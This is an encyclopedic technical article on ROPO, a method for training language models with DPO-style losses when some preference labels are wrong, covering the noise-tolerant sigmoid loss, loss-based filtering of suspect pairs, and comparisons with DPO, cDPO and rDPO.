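# ROPO: robust preference optimization against noisy preference labels

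## Wrong labels in preference data and the first corrections, 2023 to March 2024

ROPO (robust preference optimization) is a method for training a language model on pairs of responses when some of the labels saying which response is better are wrong. Liang, Chen and colleagues introduced it in April 2024 in *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*, and a much revised version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025. The published method gives less weight to labels that strongly conflict with the model's own ranking of the responses. It also discards the most suspect pairs and replaces some of them.

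### Preference pairs and DPO

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response the labeller prefers. Developers train a model on such pairs to make it more helpful or less harmful, partly because people find it easier to compare two responses than to score one. The labeller may be a person, another language model or a reward model (a network trained to score responses).

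Most methods assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. Each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r\*(x, y), and the probability that the labeller prefers the first response to the second is

p\* = σ(r\*(x, y₁) − r\*(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a reward gap of 1.39 gives 0.8, so even clean labels sometimes favour the lower-reward response. In what follows, label noise is additional to that variation.

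The older way to use preference pairs is to fit a reward model and then train the language model against it by reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, takes as the implicit reward of a response the quantity β log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model (usually the fine-tuned model that training starts from), and β controls how far the one may drift from the other. The margin t is the implicit reward of the response labelled better minus that of the response labelled worse. The DPO loss on a pair is

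ℓ(t) = −log σ(t).

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the response labelled better relative to the other one, with a strength proportional to σ(−t). This gradient weight is 0.12 at t = 2, where the model's preference firmly matches the label, 0.50 at t = 0, and 0.88 at t = −2, where its preference contradicts the label. This weighting is sensible on clean data because it concentrates training on the pairs the model gets wrong. But when a label is flipped, the more clearly the model has learned which response is better, the harder DPO pushes it toward the worse one.

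### How many labels are wrong, and what they cost

Nobody observes the true label, so researchers estimate noise by comparing one labeller with another they trust more. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected such comparisons and put the usual share of wrong labels at 20–40%, a range the later version of the ROPO paper also cites. Crowd workers erred on 19–37% of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. Error rates ranged from 15% to just over 41% for AI judges, depending on the dataset, and from 21% to 37% for reward models.

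Liang and colleagues measured label agreement on Reddit TL;DR, a collection of summaries of forum posts. Human annotators judged 200 pairs, and two language models, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-Max, judged 1,000. Agreement among the humans, the two models and the dataset's own labels ranged from 57% to 76%, which Liang and colleagues interpreted as a noise level of roughly 25–45%. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that one of the two labellers being compared is always right. If both labellers flip labels independently at the same rate η, they agree with probability (1 − η)² + η², and agreement of 57–76% then implies a flip rate of about 14–31%. This lower estimate still treats real differences of taste as mistakes.

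All these numbers describe labellers from 2023 and early 2024, and the AI judges among them are now several generations old. But *RE-PO*, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, still describes large preference datasets as substantially noisy, and lists annotator errors, inconsistent instructions and low-effort feedback among the causes.

Gao and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO on summarization and dialogue. They treated an 11-billion-parameter reward model's labels as correct and corrupted up to 50% of them. Their win rate was the share of prompts on which the trained model's output scored higher than the starting model's. Below 30% noise, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The 30-point drop for 10 points of noise reported in the paper's abstract therefore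 applies to high noise rates and is a poor guide to data with the usual amount of noise. Training still improved the model at 45% noise and made it worse only at 50%, where the labels carry no information. Liang and colleagues found DPO more sensitive to noise, with a large fall in win rate at 10% added flips, though they added those flips to datasets that were already noisy.

Gao and colleagues also tested three simple remedies. A larger β did not help in general, and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) made results worse. Removing pairs whose two responses had similar rewards helped a lot when the errors clustered in such pairs, but did not help when labels were flipped at random, because the filter was based only on the size of the reward gap and not on whether the label agreed with it.

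### What random flips do to DPO's best answer

The simplest model of wrong labels is random symmetric noise, in which every label flips with the same probability η, below one half. The alternative is instance-dependent noise, in which the probability varies with the pair and is higher, for example, when the responses are close in quality. The first corrections to DPO all assume symmetric noise.

Take a pair for which the true preference probability is p\* = 0.8, and let η = 0.2. A noisy label can favour the first response in two ways. Either the original label favoured it and survived, or the original label favoured the second response and flipped. The total probability is

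q = (1 − η)p\* + η(1 − p\*) = p\* + (1 − 2p\*)η,

which here is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Now let t be the margin of the first response over the second. DPO's expected loss on the pair is −q log σ(t) − (1 − q) log σ(−t). The slope of this expression in t is σ(t) − q, so the minimum lies where σ(t) = q. With unlimited data DPO would learn 0.68 in place of 0.8, and a margin of 0.75 in place of 1.39. The later version of the ROPO paper states this shift as a theorem.

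The ranking doesn't change, since q stays on the same side of one half as p\*. But the preference becomes weaker, so the model moves less far from the reference model. A smaller β can't fully correct this, because strong preferences shrink proportionally more than weak ones. At η = 0.2, a near-certain preference of 0.99 loses about 70% of its margin (from 4.60 to 1.35), while a weak one of 0.6 loses about 40%.

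The calculation also does not account for finite data. A real dataset usually has one label per pair, and a large model can memorize the flipped ones. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li address finite data. They analyse training that stops after a finite number of steps and derive how generalization decays with the noise rate, given the data distribution and the number of samples.

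### cDPO: a limit on trust in any one label

Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in a 2023 note, *A note on DPO with noisy preferences and relationship to IPO*. The user assumes a flip rate ε, and the loss puts weight 1 − ε on the given label and ε on its reverse:

ℓ_cDPO(t) = (1 − ε)ℓ(t) + εℓ(−t).

This is label smoothing, a standard technique in classification that replaces a hard target of 1 with a softer one, such as 0.9. Its gradient weight is σ(−t) − ε, which reaches zero when σ(t) = 1 − ε and turns negative beyond that point. With ε = 0.2, training therefore widens the margin on a pair up to 1.39 and narrows it if it goes higher. Plain DPO's loss keeps falling as t grows, so on a pair with a single label the best margin is infinite. IPO, which Mitchell's title mentions, is a related method whose squared loss also moves the margin towards a fixed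 finite value.

cDPO guards against overconfidence, but it adds to the shift that flipped labels cause. In the running example, the noisy labels favour the first response with probability 0.68. Smoothing mixes them a second time, which lowers the probability to 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.608 and the margin to 0.44.

Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, argue that the bias from smoothing can be worth accepting because smoothing also lowers variance. Without smoothing, the gradient is correct on average but varies with the sampled label. With ε = 1/2 it no longer depends on the label, so it has no variance but also carries no information about the preference. The expected squared error is smallest in between, at ε = 2p\*(1 − p\*) for each pair, or 0.32 when p\* = 0.8. In simulated logistic regressions with few examples relative to the number of parameters,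 smoothing chosen from the true probabilities reduced the average test loss. Real preference data do not come with true probabilities, though, and on language models Huang and colleagues compared their adaptive scheme with DPO under a fixed smoothing value. Their results give more support to smoothing that varies by pair than to cDPO's single ε.

### rDPO: an estimate of the clean loss

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, wanted something different: the answer DPO would have reached on clean labels. Their method, robust DPO (rDPO), changes cDPO's plus sign to a minus and rescales:

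ℓ_rDPO(t) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(t) − εℓ(−t)] / (1 − 2ε).

To see why this works, suppose ε equals the real flip rate, and let t be the margin in the direction of the clean label. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct and the loss is as written. With probability ε the label is flipped, and t and −t change places. In the average over both cases, ℓ(t) has the coefficient [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1, and the two terms in ℓ(−t) cancel. The expected loss on noisy labels therefore equals the DPO loss on clean ones, so the noisy-label loss is an unbiased estimate of the clean loss.

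In the example, rDPO learns (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.2 this is 0.48/0.6 = 0.8, the true value. The trouble is that the user has to supply ε:

| Assumed flip rate ε (true rate 0.2) | Probability rDPO learns | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.800 | 1.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.950 | 2.94 |

Overestimating ε does much more harm than underestimating it. When ε is 0.32 or higher, the example has no finite solution, and the margin grows without limit.

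Ray Chowdhury and colleagues criticize cDPO for being biased, and they make the same criticism of the ordinary negative log-likelihood of the noisy labels, −log[(1 − ε)σ(t) + εσ(−t)]. The second criticism is weaker because, although that loss does not equal the clean loss on average, with the right ε it is also minimized at 0.8 in the example. The cDPO loss is an upper bound on it, and minimizing the bound instead moves the result from 0.8 to 0.608.

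The guarantee for rDPO concerns the gap in expected reward between the trained model and the best possible one. With n preference pairs and d parameters, the gap shrinks in proportion to

1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n).

Noise therefore multiplies the error by 1/(1 − 2ε), and rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs on clean data, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 at 0.4. The proof assumes random symmetric noise at a known rate, training data that cover the relevant kinds of response well, and a log-linear model, in which training changes only the last layer's weights. For full neural networks, the paper's bound on the estimation error does not shrink to zero as data accumulate.

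The rDPO experiments cover both a known and an unknown flip rate. For the known rate, the researchers flipped 40% of 10,000 preference pairs and used them to train a small model, GPT-2 large, to write positive film reviews. After 1,000 steps, rDPO scored a mean reward of 0.99 on the noisy data, against 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO trained on clean data also scored 0.99. For the unknown rate, they used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues and tried assumed flip rates (ε) from 0.1 to 0.4. The best was 0.1, well below the noise estimates of the time. With Llama-2-7b, rDPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, DPO by 45.8% and cDPO by 39.2%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to cDPO, which ran with the ε that had worked best for rDPO.

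Hugging Face's TRL, a widely used training library, soon included both corrections, cDPO and rDPO. Its manual, *TRL documentation*, at one time described them side by side, and the same setting, label_smoothing, supplied ε to either. Switching between them without changing that setting would have reversed its effect, because a larger ε moves the preference probability learned by cDPO towards one half and the one learned by rDPO away from it. The library's 2026 manual, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, still lists rDPO, with 0.1 as a typical value for the setting, but no longer lists cDPO.

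The gradient weights show how differently the two methods treat a single pair. For rDPO the weight is

[(1 − ε)σ(−t) + εσ(t)] / (1 − 2ε) = σ(−t) + ε/(1 − 2ε),

so it is DPO's weight plus a constant, where cDPO's is DPO's weight minus one. With ε = 0.2:

| Margin t | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (model contradicts the label) | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 2 (model agrees with the label) | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 |

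rDPO pushes harder than DPO on every label, flipped ones included, and relies on the correct labels outnumbering the wrong ones. Its weight never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), one third in this case, so on a pair with one label it never stops widening the margin. The proof rules out that runaway by assuming bounded model outputs, but a large network that can memorize its training set has no such bound built in. cDPO does stop, at the cost of a weaker answer. In all three columns the largest weight falls on the label that the model contradicts most, and in a partly trained model those are the labels most likely to be wrong. Liang and colleagues built the first ROPO loss to reverse that pattern, without an assumed flip rate.

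## The first ROPO, April 2024: a loss that flipped labels do not shift

The first version of ROPO was only a loss function, and the second version, a month later, added the steps that discard and replace pairs. The loss keeps DPO's margin, reference model and data, and changes only how strongly each label affects training.

### From a gradient weight to a loss

Liang and colleagues take a firm contradiction between model and label as a sign that the label may be wrong. They multiply DPO's gradient weight, σ(−t), by σ(t), the probability that the model itself gives to the label, which yields

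w(t) = σ(t)σ(−t).

This weight peaks at 0.25 when t = 0 and falls towards zero on both sides. At t = −4, where the model gives the label a probability of 1.8%, the weight is 0.018, compared with 0.98 for DPO.

A gradient weight is minus the slope of a loss, so integrating it recovers the loss. The derivative of σ(−t) is −σ(t)σ(−t), so up to a constant the loss is

ℓ_sig(t) = σ(−t).

This sigmoid loss is the probability the model assigns to the reverse of the label. It never exceeds 1, whereas DPO's loss, −log σ(t), has no upper limit.

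### Why flips leave the best answer alone

Flipping a label turns t into −t, and σ(−t) + σ(t) = 1. The losses for a label and for its reverse therefore add up to the same number whatever the model. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if its values over all possible labels have a constant sum, and prove that symmetric losses tolerate random symmetric noise. With two possible labels the proof takes one line. Let R(θ) be the average loss on clean labels of a model with parameters θ. At flip rate η the average loss becomes

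R_η(θ) = (1 − η)R(θ) + η(1 − R(θ)) = η + (1 − 2η)R(θ).

For any η below one half, this is the clean loss times a positive number, plus a constant. Both losses therefore rank all models in the same order and are minimized by the same models, even if the model being trained is too small to fit the preferences well. The average gradient also points in the same direction.

Ghosh and colleagues had already listed the sigmoid loss among the two-label losses known to qualify. The loss they study, mean absolute error, equals 2 − 2u, where u is the probability that the model gives to the label. Here u = σ(t), so the error is 2σ(−t), which is twice the sigmoid loss. ROPO's contribution was to apply the sigmoid loss to DPO's implicit rewards.

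The same property explains why the user doesn't need to supply a flip rate ε. Applying rDPO's correction to the sigmoid loss gives [σ(−t) − ε]/(1 − 2ε), which is the sigmoid loss shifted and rescaled, so the correction doesn't move the minimum.

For a single pair, let p = σ(t) be the learned probability that the first response is better, and q the probability that a noisy label favours it. The expected loss is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, a straight line in p with slope

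1 − 2q = (1 − 2η)(1 − 2p\*).

In the running example (p\* = 0.8), the slope is −0.6 on clean labels and −0.36 at η = 0.2. Both slopes are negative, so the best answer is p = 1 in both cases. If p\* is below one half, the slope is positive and the best answer is p = 0. This is the noise-tolerance theorem in the later version of the paper.

The theorem concerns averages over unlimited data. At a flip rate of 0.4, the average gradient is only a fifth of its clean size, while the randomness of individual labels remains. The finite-data bound that Ghosh and colleagues prove therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η), the same factor as in rDPO's guarantee. Their experiments show the effect on two-class film reviews, where flipping 30% of the labels reduced accuracy from 88% to 74% under mean absolute error and from 88% to 65% under cross-entropy, the family that includes DPO's loss.

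Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to preference learning in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. They trained a small reward model on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher reward. Flipping 40% of the labels still lowered accuracy under the sigmoid loss, from 91% to 69%, but by less than under DPO's loss, where it fell from 90% to 58%.

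### When the noise is not uniform

If the flip rate varies from pair to pair, the slope for each pair still has the right sign as long as that pair's own rate is below one half. A model flexible enough to treat every pair separately would learn the right direction. Real models share parameters across pairs, so the guarantee for them is weaker. Ghosh and colleagues bound the clean loss of the noisy solution by R_min/(1 − 2η_max), where R_min is the lowest clean loss available and η_max is the highest flip rate. If every pair has p\* = 0.8, R_min is at least 0.2, so with a maximum flip rate of 0.4 the bound is at least 1, which every model satisfies.

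Bias towards one kind of response is a harder case. Liang and colleagues argue that noise with different flip rates for the two labels is equivalent to symmetric noise, because swapping the positions of two responses also swaps the label. Nishimori and colleagues turn this into a lemma and apply it to labellers who favour GPT-4's answers over those of an older model regardless of quality. The argument works for a labeller who favours whichever response comes first, provided the order is random, but not for one who favours a source, because that labeller prefers the same answer in either position.

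Suppose such a labeller makes no mistakes when GPT-4's answer is better but errs 40% of the time when it is worse. If clean labels would favour GPT-4's answer on a pair with probability 0.4, the noisy labels favour it with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. The sigmoid loss then trains the model to prefer GPT-4's answer with certainty, even though clean labels would favour the other answer more often.

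### The cost of certainty

The sigmoid loss is robust to flipped labels because it is a straight line, but the line's minimum always lies at one end, so the model learns both a 60% preference and a 99% preference as certain. Unlike rDPO, the sigmoid loss doesn't need the flip rate ε, but it recovers only which response is better, not how strongly it is preferred.

That may be enough for some purposes. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a model whose implicit rewards put responses in the right order has a higher expected true reward than the reference model. But p = 1 corresponds to an infinite margin at every value of β, so β does not set a finite distance from the reference model, whereas in DPO it does when preferences are mixed. In practice, the model's movement is limited because the gradient weight shrinks as the margin grows, so how far it moves depends partly on the learning rate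 and the length of training.

### Mixing DPO back in

For these reasons Liang and colleagues did not train on the sigmoid loss alone. They kept some DPO loss because it gives softer probabilities, which they suggest might help a model avoid discriminating against minorities, and because DPO's emphasis on contradicted labels is useful when the labels are clean. The first version gave the DPO loss a fixed weight of 0.1 and the sigmoid loss a tuned multiplier, with values up to 2,000. The second version replaced the two weights by one setting, α ≥ 1:

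ℓ_ROPO(t) = [4α/(1 + α)²] ℓ(t) + [4α²/(1 + α)²] σ(−t).

The sigmoid loss has α times the weight of the DPO loss, and a common factor scales both so that the largest possible gradient weight is 1. With α = 14, the value in the second version's main experiments, the coefficients are 0.25 for the DPO loss and 3.48 for the sigmoid loss.

Image classification researchers had mixed losses this way for years. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) describes combining cross-entropy with robust losses that underfit, and cites symmetric cross-entropy, a 2019 weighted average of cross-entropy and mean absolute error. With two labels, symmetric cross-entropy is the same mixture that ROPO uses.

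Any DPO loss in the mixture breaks the exact guarantee. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives the probability that the mixture learns:

p − q = α(2q − 1)p(1 − p).

Neither this equation nor the following numbers come from the ROPO paper. They follow from its loss.

| Loss | p\* = 0.8, clean | p\* = 0.8, 20% flipped | p\* = 0.6, clean | p\* = 0.6, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
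| DPO | 0.800 | 0.680 | 0.600 | 0.560 |
| Mixture, α = 2 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.617 |
| Mixture, α = 14 | 0.978 | 0.944 | 0.885 | 0.814 |
| Sigmoid loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At α = 14, the mixture's probability in the running example moves from 0.978 to 0.944, a much smaller shift than DPO's. The advantage is smaller when measured by the margin, which falls by 26% for the mixture (from 3.81 to 2.83) and by 46% for DPO. On the weak preference, the mixture's probability moves by 0.07, more than DPO's 0.04. So the mixture is approximately noise-tolerant for clear preferences, and less so for close ones. The DPO term restores some difference between strong and weak preferences, but a 60% preference still comes out as 88%.

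### Labels that the model contradicts

The losses differ most in the gradient weight they give to a label that strongly conflicts with the model's ranking. The table shows these weights at three margins, with ε = 0.2 for cDPO and rDPO and α = 14 for the mixture. The last column divides the first weight by the second, because changing the learning rate can rescale a whole row.

| Loss | t = −4 | t = 0 | t = 4 | Weight at −4 relative to 0 |
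|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.96 |
| cDPO | 0.78 | 0.30 | −0.18 | 2.61 |
| rDPO | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 1.58 |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Mixture | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

The sigmoid loss almost ignores the contradicted label, and the mixture gives it about a third of the weight of an undecided pair.

This is also the main objection to ROPO's loss. A margin of −4 may mean that the label is wrong, or that the label is right and the model has not yet learned the preference. The loss depends only on t, so it treats both cases the same. If the model's probabilities were correct and 20% of labels were flipped, about 93% of the labels at t = −4 would be flipped, so it would be sensible to ignore them. But if the model had a systematic mistake, such as a bias toward long answers, the loss would ignore the labels that could correct it.

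Every other symmetric loss has the same problem. If ℓ(t) + ℓ(−t) is constant, the gradient weight is the same at t and −t, so a label the model disagrees with never gets more weight than one it agrees with equally firmly. The unhinged loss comes closest to avoiding this, because it is a straight line in t and gives every label the same weight throughout training. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) identifies it as essentially the only convex symmetric loss. In the digit experiment of Nishimori and colleagues, the unhinged loss reached 78% accuracy on data without added flips, compared with 91% for the sigmoid loss.

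The objection is less serious for DPO than for ordinary classification. If DPO training starts from the reference model, every pair begins at t = 0, where the sigmoid loss gives it full weight. A correct label loses influence only if training on other pairs pushes the model against it, but recovery is then slow. Ghosh and colleagues warn of the same problem with mean absolute error, whose gradients can quickly become too small for efficient training.

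The DPO term partly addresses this by keeping the mixture's weight from falling below 0.25, however negative the margin becomes, so a hard but correct label always has some influence on training. But a flipped label at the same margin has the same influence, and a smaller α increases it for both.

Nishimori and colleagues tested the DPO term by training Llama-3.2-3B on 20,000 pairs, once with the mixture at α = 14 and once with the sigmoid loss alone. GPT-4o-mini compared the outputs with reference responses. Without added flips, the mixture won 86.3% of comparisons and the sigmoid loss 85.8% on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues (Anthropic-HH). On UltraFeedback, a dataset with labels from GPT-4, the rates were 62.9% and 63.3%. The mixture was not clearly ahead on either dataset, as it should have been if ignoring hard but correct labels did much damage. With 40% of labels flipped,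 the sigmoid loss was ahead by 0.9 points on Anthropic-HH and 2.3 on UltraFeedback. These results suggest that the DPO term adds little, though they come from one small model trained for one epoch.

### The first experiments

Liang and colleagues tested the first version on summarization with TL;DR, dialogue with Anthropic-HH, and question answering with HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers. They used four base models of 2.8 to 13 billion parameters. They flipped 20% or 40% of the labels at random and used GPT-4 as the main judge.

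The clearest result came from TL;DR. As added flips rose from 0 to 40%, DPO's win rate fell from 73.2% to 46.7% and ROPO's from 82.3% to 71.2%. ROPO thus lost 11 points where DPO lost 26. A separate comparison with human-written references shows how much the result depends on the dataset:

| Win rate against human references (%) | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, DPO | 56.3 | 45.2 | 41.3 |
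| TL;DR, ROPO | 68.3 | 66.9 | 59.2 |
| Anthropic-HH, DPO | 60.8 | 60.0 | 56.8 |
| Anthropic-HH, ROPO | 61.8 | 60.2 | 59.0 |

The largest gap on Anthropic-HH is about two points, which is too small to be strong evidence given how much results varied between runs. In direct comparisons with DPO, ROPO won 77% in a single run at temperature 0 (no random sampling) and an average of 72% over 20 runs at temperature 0.5, with a spread of about eight points.

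The settings may explain part of the contrast. One Anthropic-HH run, shown in the loss curves in the paper's appendix, used a sigmoid multiplier of 0.2 and a DPO loss weight of 0.1, a ratio of only 2. At that ratio, flipping 20% of the labels moves the running example from 0.90 to 0.80, nearly as far as it moves DPO. On TL;DR the multipliers were higher, and the training loss was closer to the one the theorem covers.

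ROPO's lead on TL;DR before any labels are flipped (9 points in the main test and 12 against human references) has two possible explanations. Liang and colleagues attribute such leads to wrong labels already in the data, which fits their estimate of the noise in TL;DR. But even with perfectly clean labels, training with the ROPO loss pushes toward much larger margins than DPO does, and a model that moves further from its starting point may win more comparisons for that reason alone. Running DPO with a smaller β, which also lets the model move further, would help separate the two explanations.

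Human judges checked 100 items. A win rate from a sample that size is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the check could confirm a gap as large as the one on TL;DR with 40% of labels flipped, but not the smaller differences on Anthropic-HH.

Liang and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, ROPO was the first preference method with a guarantee of noise tolerance, but rDPO had appeared a month earlier with its own guarantee. The claim holds in a narrower sense, since ROPO's sigmoid loss, unlike rDPO, does not require a known flip rate. But the sigmoid loss's guarantee does not cover the mixture they trained with. They also did not cite or test rDPO, so the first experiments could not show whether a loss that needs no flip rate does better than a correction with a well-chosen rate.

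## The second ROPO, May 2024 to ICML 2025: discarding and replacing suspect pairs

The sigmoid loss reduces the influence of a flipped label but leaves the label in the training data. In May 2024 Liang and colleagues rewrote their paper around a procedure that also removes pairs. The procedure trains the model on the mixed loss, drops the pairs with the largest loss, adds new pairs for their prompts, and trains the model again.

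### One problem for the model and the data

The procedure comes from an optimization problem in which every pair i has a weight w_i. Let ℓ_i(θ) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on pair i, and let ρ be the filtering ratio, the share of the N pairs to discard. The problem is to choose θ and the weights together so as to

minimize (1/N) Σ w_i ℓ_i(θ), subject to 0 ≤ w_i ≤ 1 and Σ w_i = N_ρ,

where N_ρ is (1 − ρ)N rounded down. Without the condition on the sum, setting every weight to zero would be optimal.

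Although the weights may take any value from 0 to 1, the best ones are always 0 or 1 when no two pairs have the same loss. The paper's Theorem 3.1 proves this, and also that a solution exists if the loss is continuous and the parameters lie in a closed and bounded set. To see why the best weights are 0 or 1, suppose that a pair with loss 0.3 has a weight below 1 while a pair with loss 0.9 has a weight above 0. Moving 0.1 of weight from the high-loss pair to the low-loss pair keeps the sum of the weights the same and lowers the weighted total loss by 0.06. Such moves remain possible until the N_ρ pairs with the smallest losses have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. Statisticians call the result a trimmed loss.

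*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that ROPO can discard a suspect label but can't reverse it, because its weights are never negative. Reversing suspect labels would recover more information, but it improves the data only if more than half of them are wrong.

Nothing in the problem refers to whether a label is correct. In the running example (a true preference of 0.8, with 20% of labels flipped), suppose a model ranks 100 such pairs correctly. On average, 32 labels contradict the model, of which 16 are flipped and 16 are genuine labels from the minority who prefer the other response. Both kinds have the same margins, so the filter cannot separate them. With ρ = 0.2, it discards 20 of these 32 pairs, about half of which have flipped labels. The flip rate among the remaining pairs falls from 20% to 12.5%. But because filtering also removes genuine minority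 labels, the share of labels favouring the better response rises from 68% to 85%, above the true 80%.

Unlike the filter that Gao and colleagues tested, ROPO's filter depends on whether the label agrees with the model and needs no separate reward model.

### What the convergence claim covers

Solving for the model and the weights at once is hard, so ROPO alternates between training the model with the weights fixed and recomputing the weights with the model fixed. Liang and colleagues argue that this process must converge because the objective is never negative and never increases.

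The argument is valid if each step finds the exact minimum on fixed data, but even then it shows only that the value of the objective converges, not that the model is the best one available or that the discarded labels are wrong. A biased model could discard correct labels that contradict its bias while the objective still falls. The argument does not extend to the full method, because real training minimizes the loss only approximately and the resampling step changes the data between rounds.

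### New pairs for discarded prompts

Discarding a pair also discards its prompt. Liang and colleagues give the example of a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination, which the filter might remove because its label is wrong. Their remedy is a form of rejection sampling, in which a model generates several candidates and keeps the best:

1. For each discarded pair, the model in training generates K = 3 new responses to the prompt.
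2. Each of the two original responses is paired with each new one, which makes six candidate pairs. In all of them the label favours the original response.
3. The candidate with the lowest loss joins the training data.

For a dataset of 64,000 pairs and ρ = 0.2, one round requires generating 38,400 new responses and calculating losses for 76,800 candidates. This adds significant computation, though it involves no external model.

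The new labels are correct only if both original responses are better than anything the model writes. Liang and colleagues say that treating the model's own answers as worse suppresses harmful content in them and makes outputs more diverse. On TL;DR, however, their own results conflict with the assumption. With 20% of labels flipped, GPT-4 preferred Llama-2-7B's summaries to those marked as preferred in the dataset in 58% of comparisons after one epoch (one pass through the data) and in 78% after three. If the training posts resemble the test posts, GPT-4 would disagree with most of the labels that rank an original summary above the model's.

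Keeping only the lowest-loss candidate should remove some of these bad labels. But the lowest loss means the largest margin, so this step tends to select pairs whose labels already match the model's ranking. Such pairs have little effect on training, because the mixed loss gives them a small gradient weight. The new pair also does not restore the information about which of the two original responses is better.

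### Can the loss find the flipped labels?

Filtering by loss works only if flipped labels have larger losses than correct ones before training finishes. Two theorems in the paper compare DPO with the sigmoid loss on a pair with a correct label and a pair with a flipped one. They assume that the model's preference probabilities on both pairs are within δ of the best probabilities for the loss in question on noisy data, and concern how small δ must be to guarantee that the flipped label has the larger loss.

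For DPO, Theorem 3.3 gives

δ < ½(1 − 2η)(p₁ + p₂ − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the true probabilities of the two correct labels. In the paper's example, η is 30% and both probabilities are 60%. DPO's best model then gives the correct label a probability of 54% and the flipped label 46%. The two are 8 points apart, so the model must be within 4 points of its optimum on each. For the sigmoid loss, the best model gives the two labels probabilities of 100% and 0%, and Theorem 3.5 requires only δ < 50 points.

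This comparison makes the sigmoid loss look better than it is, because its optimum is also much further away. At the start of training the model gives every label a probability of 50%, which is 4 points from DPO's optimum and 50 points from the sigmoid loss's. Both models therefore start exactly at the limit, and each only needs to move towards the better response on each pair. The sigmoid loss has an advantage only if training with it separates the two kinds of label more, relative to the model's random errors. Both theorems also assume that a correct label always favours the better response, which leaves out the genuine minority labels in the running example.

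For a fixed model, the filter discards the same 20% of pairs whether it uses the DPO loss, the sigmoid loss or their mixture. All three losses fall as the margin t rises, so they rank the pairs in the same order.

Any difference must therefore come from training. Liang and colleagues found one when they trained Llama-2-7B on TL;DR with each method and examined the 20% of pairs with the largest losses. About 60% of those pairs had flipped labels under ROPO, compared with about 34% under DPO. Under DPO, the losses of flipped and unflipped pairs also became more alike during training. This is probably because DPO gives heavy weight to labels that contradict the model's current preferences, so the model gradually learns the flipped labels and their losses are no longer unusually large.

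The paper does not state the flip rate for these figures. It was probably 20%, because at 40%, choosing pairs at random would find more flipped labels than the 34% reported for DPO. If it was 20%, ROPO's filter removed 60% of the flipped pairs, leaving a flip rate of 10% in the remaining data. It also discarded a tenth of the unflipped pairs, though some of those were probably mislabeled from the start.

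### The main results

The main experiments used Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B with three datasets: UltraFeedback Binarized, Alpaca Comparison (instructions with responses scored by GPT-4) and TL;DR. The researchers flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels at random and set α = 14 and ρ = 0.2. For the two instruction datasets, GPT-4 compared the models' outputs with answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. For TL;DR, it compared the outputs with the dataset's preferred summaries of 500 posts.

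| Win rate (%) | DPO, no added flips | DPO, 40% | rDPO, 40% | ROPO, no added flips | ROPO, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 90.6 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 91.1 | 87.7 |
| Mistral, Alpaca | 69.8 | 65.8 | 66.3 | 75.4 | 74.0 |
| Mistral, TL;DR | 63.0 | 49.6 | 52.6 | 79.0 | 75.8 |
| Llama-2, UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 51.1 | 44.7 | 49.9 | 55.9 | 54.5 |
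| Llama-2, TL;DR | 56.8 | 35.2 | 46.0 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

ROPO had the highest win rate in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and flip rate. With 40% of the preference labels flipped, its win rate fell by at most 3.4 points, while DPO's fell by between 4 and 22. Win rates from samples of this size are uncertain by about three or four points either way, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. The gaps on TL;DR are far too large to be explained by sampling error, but ROPO's lead over rDPO on Mistral with UltraFeedback (4.5 points at 40% flips) is less certain.

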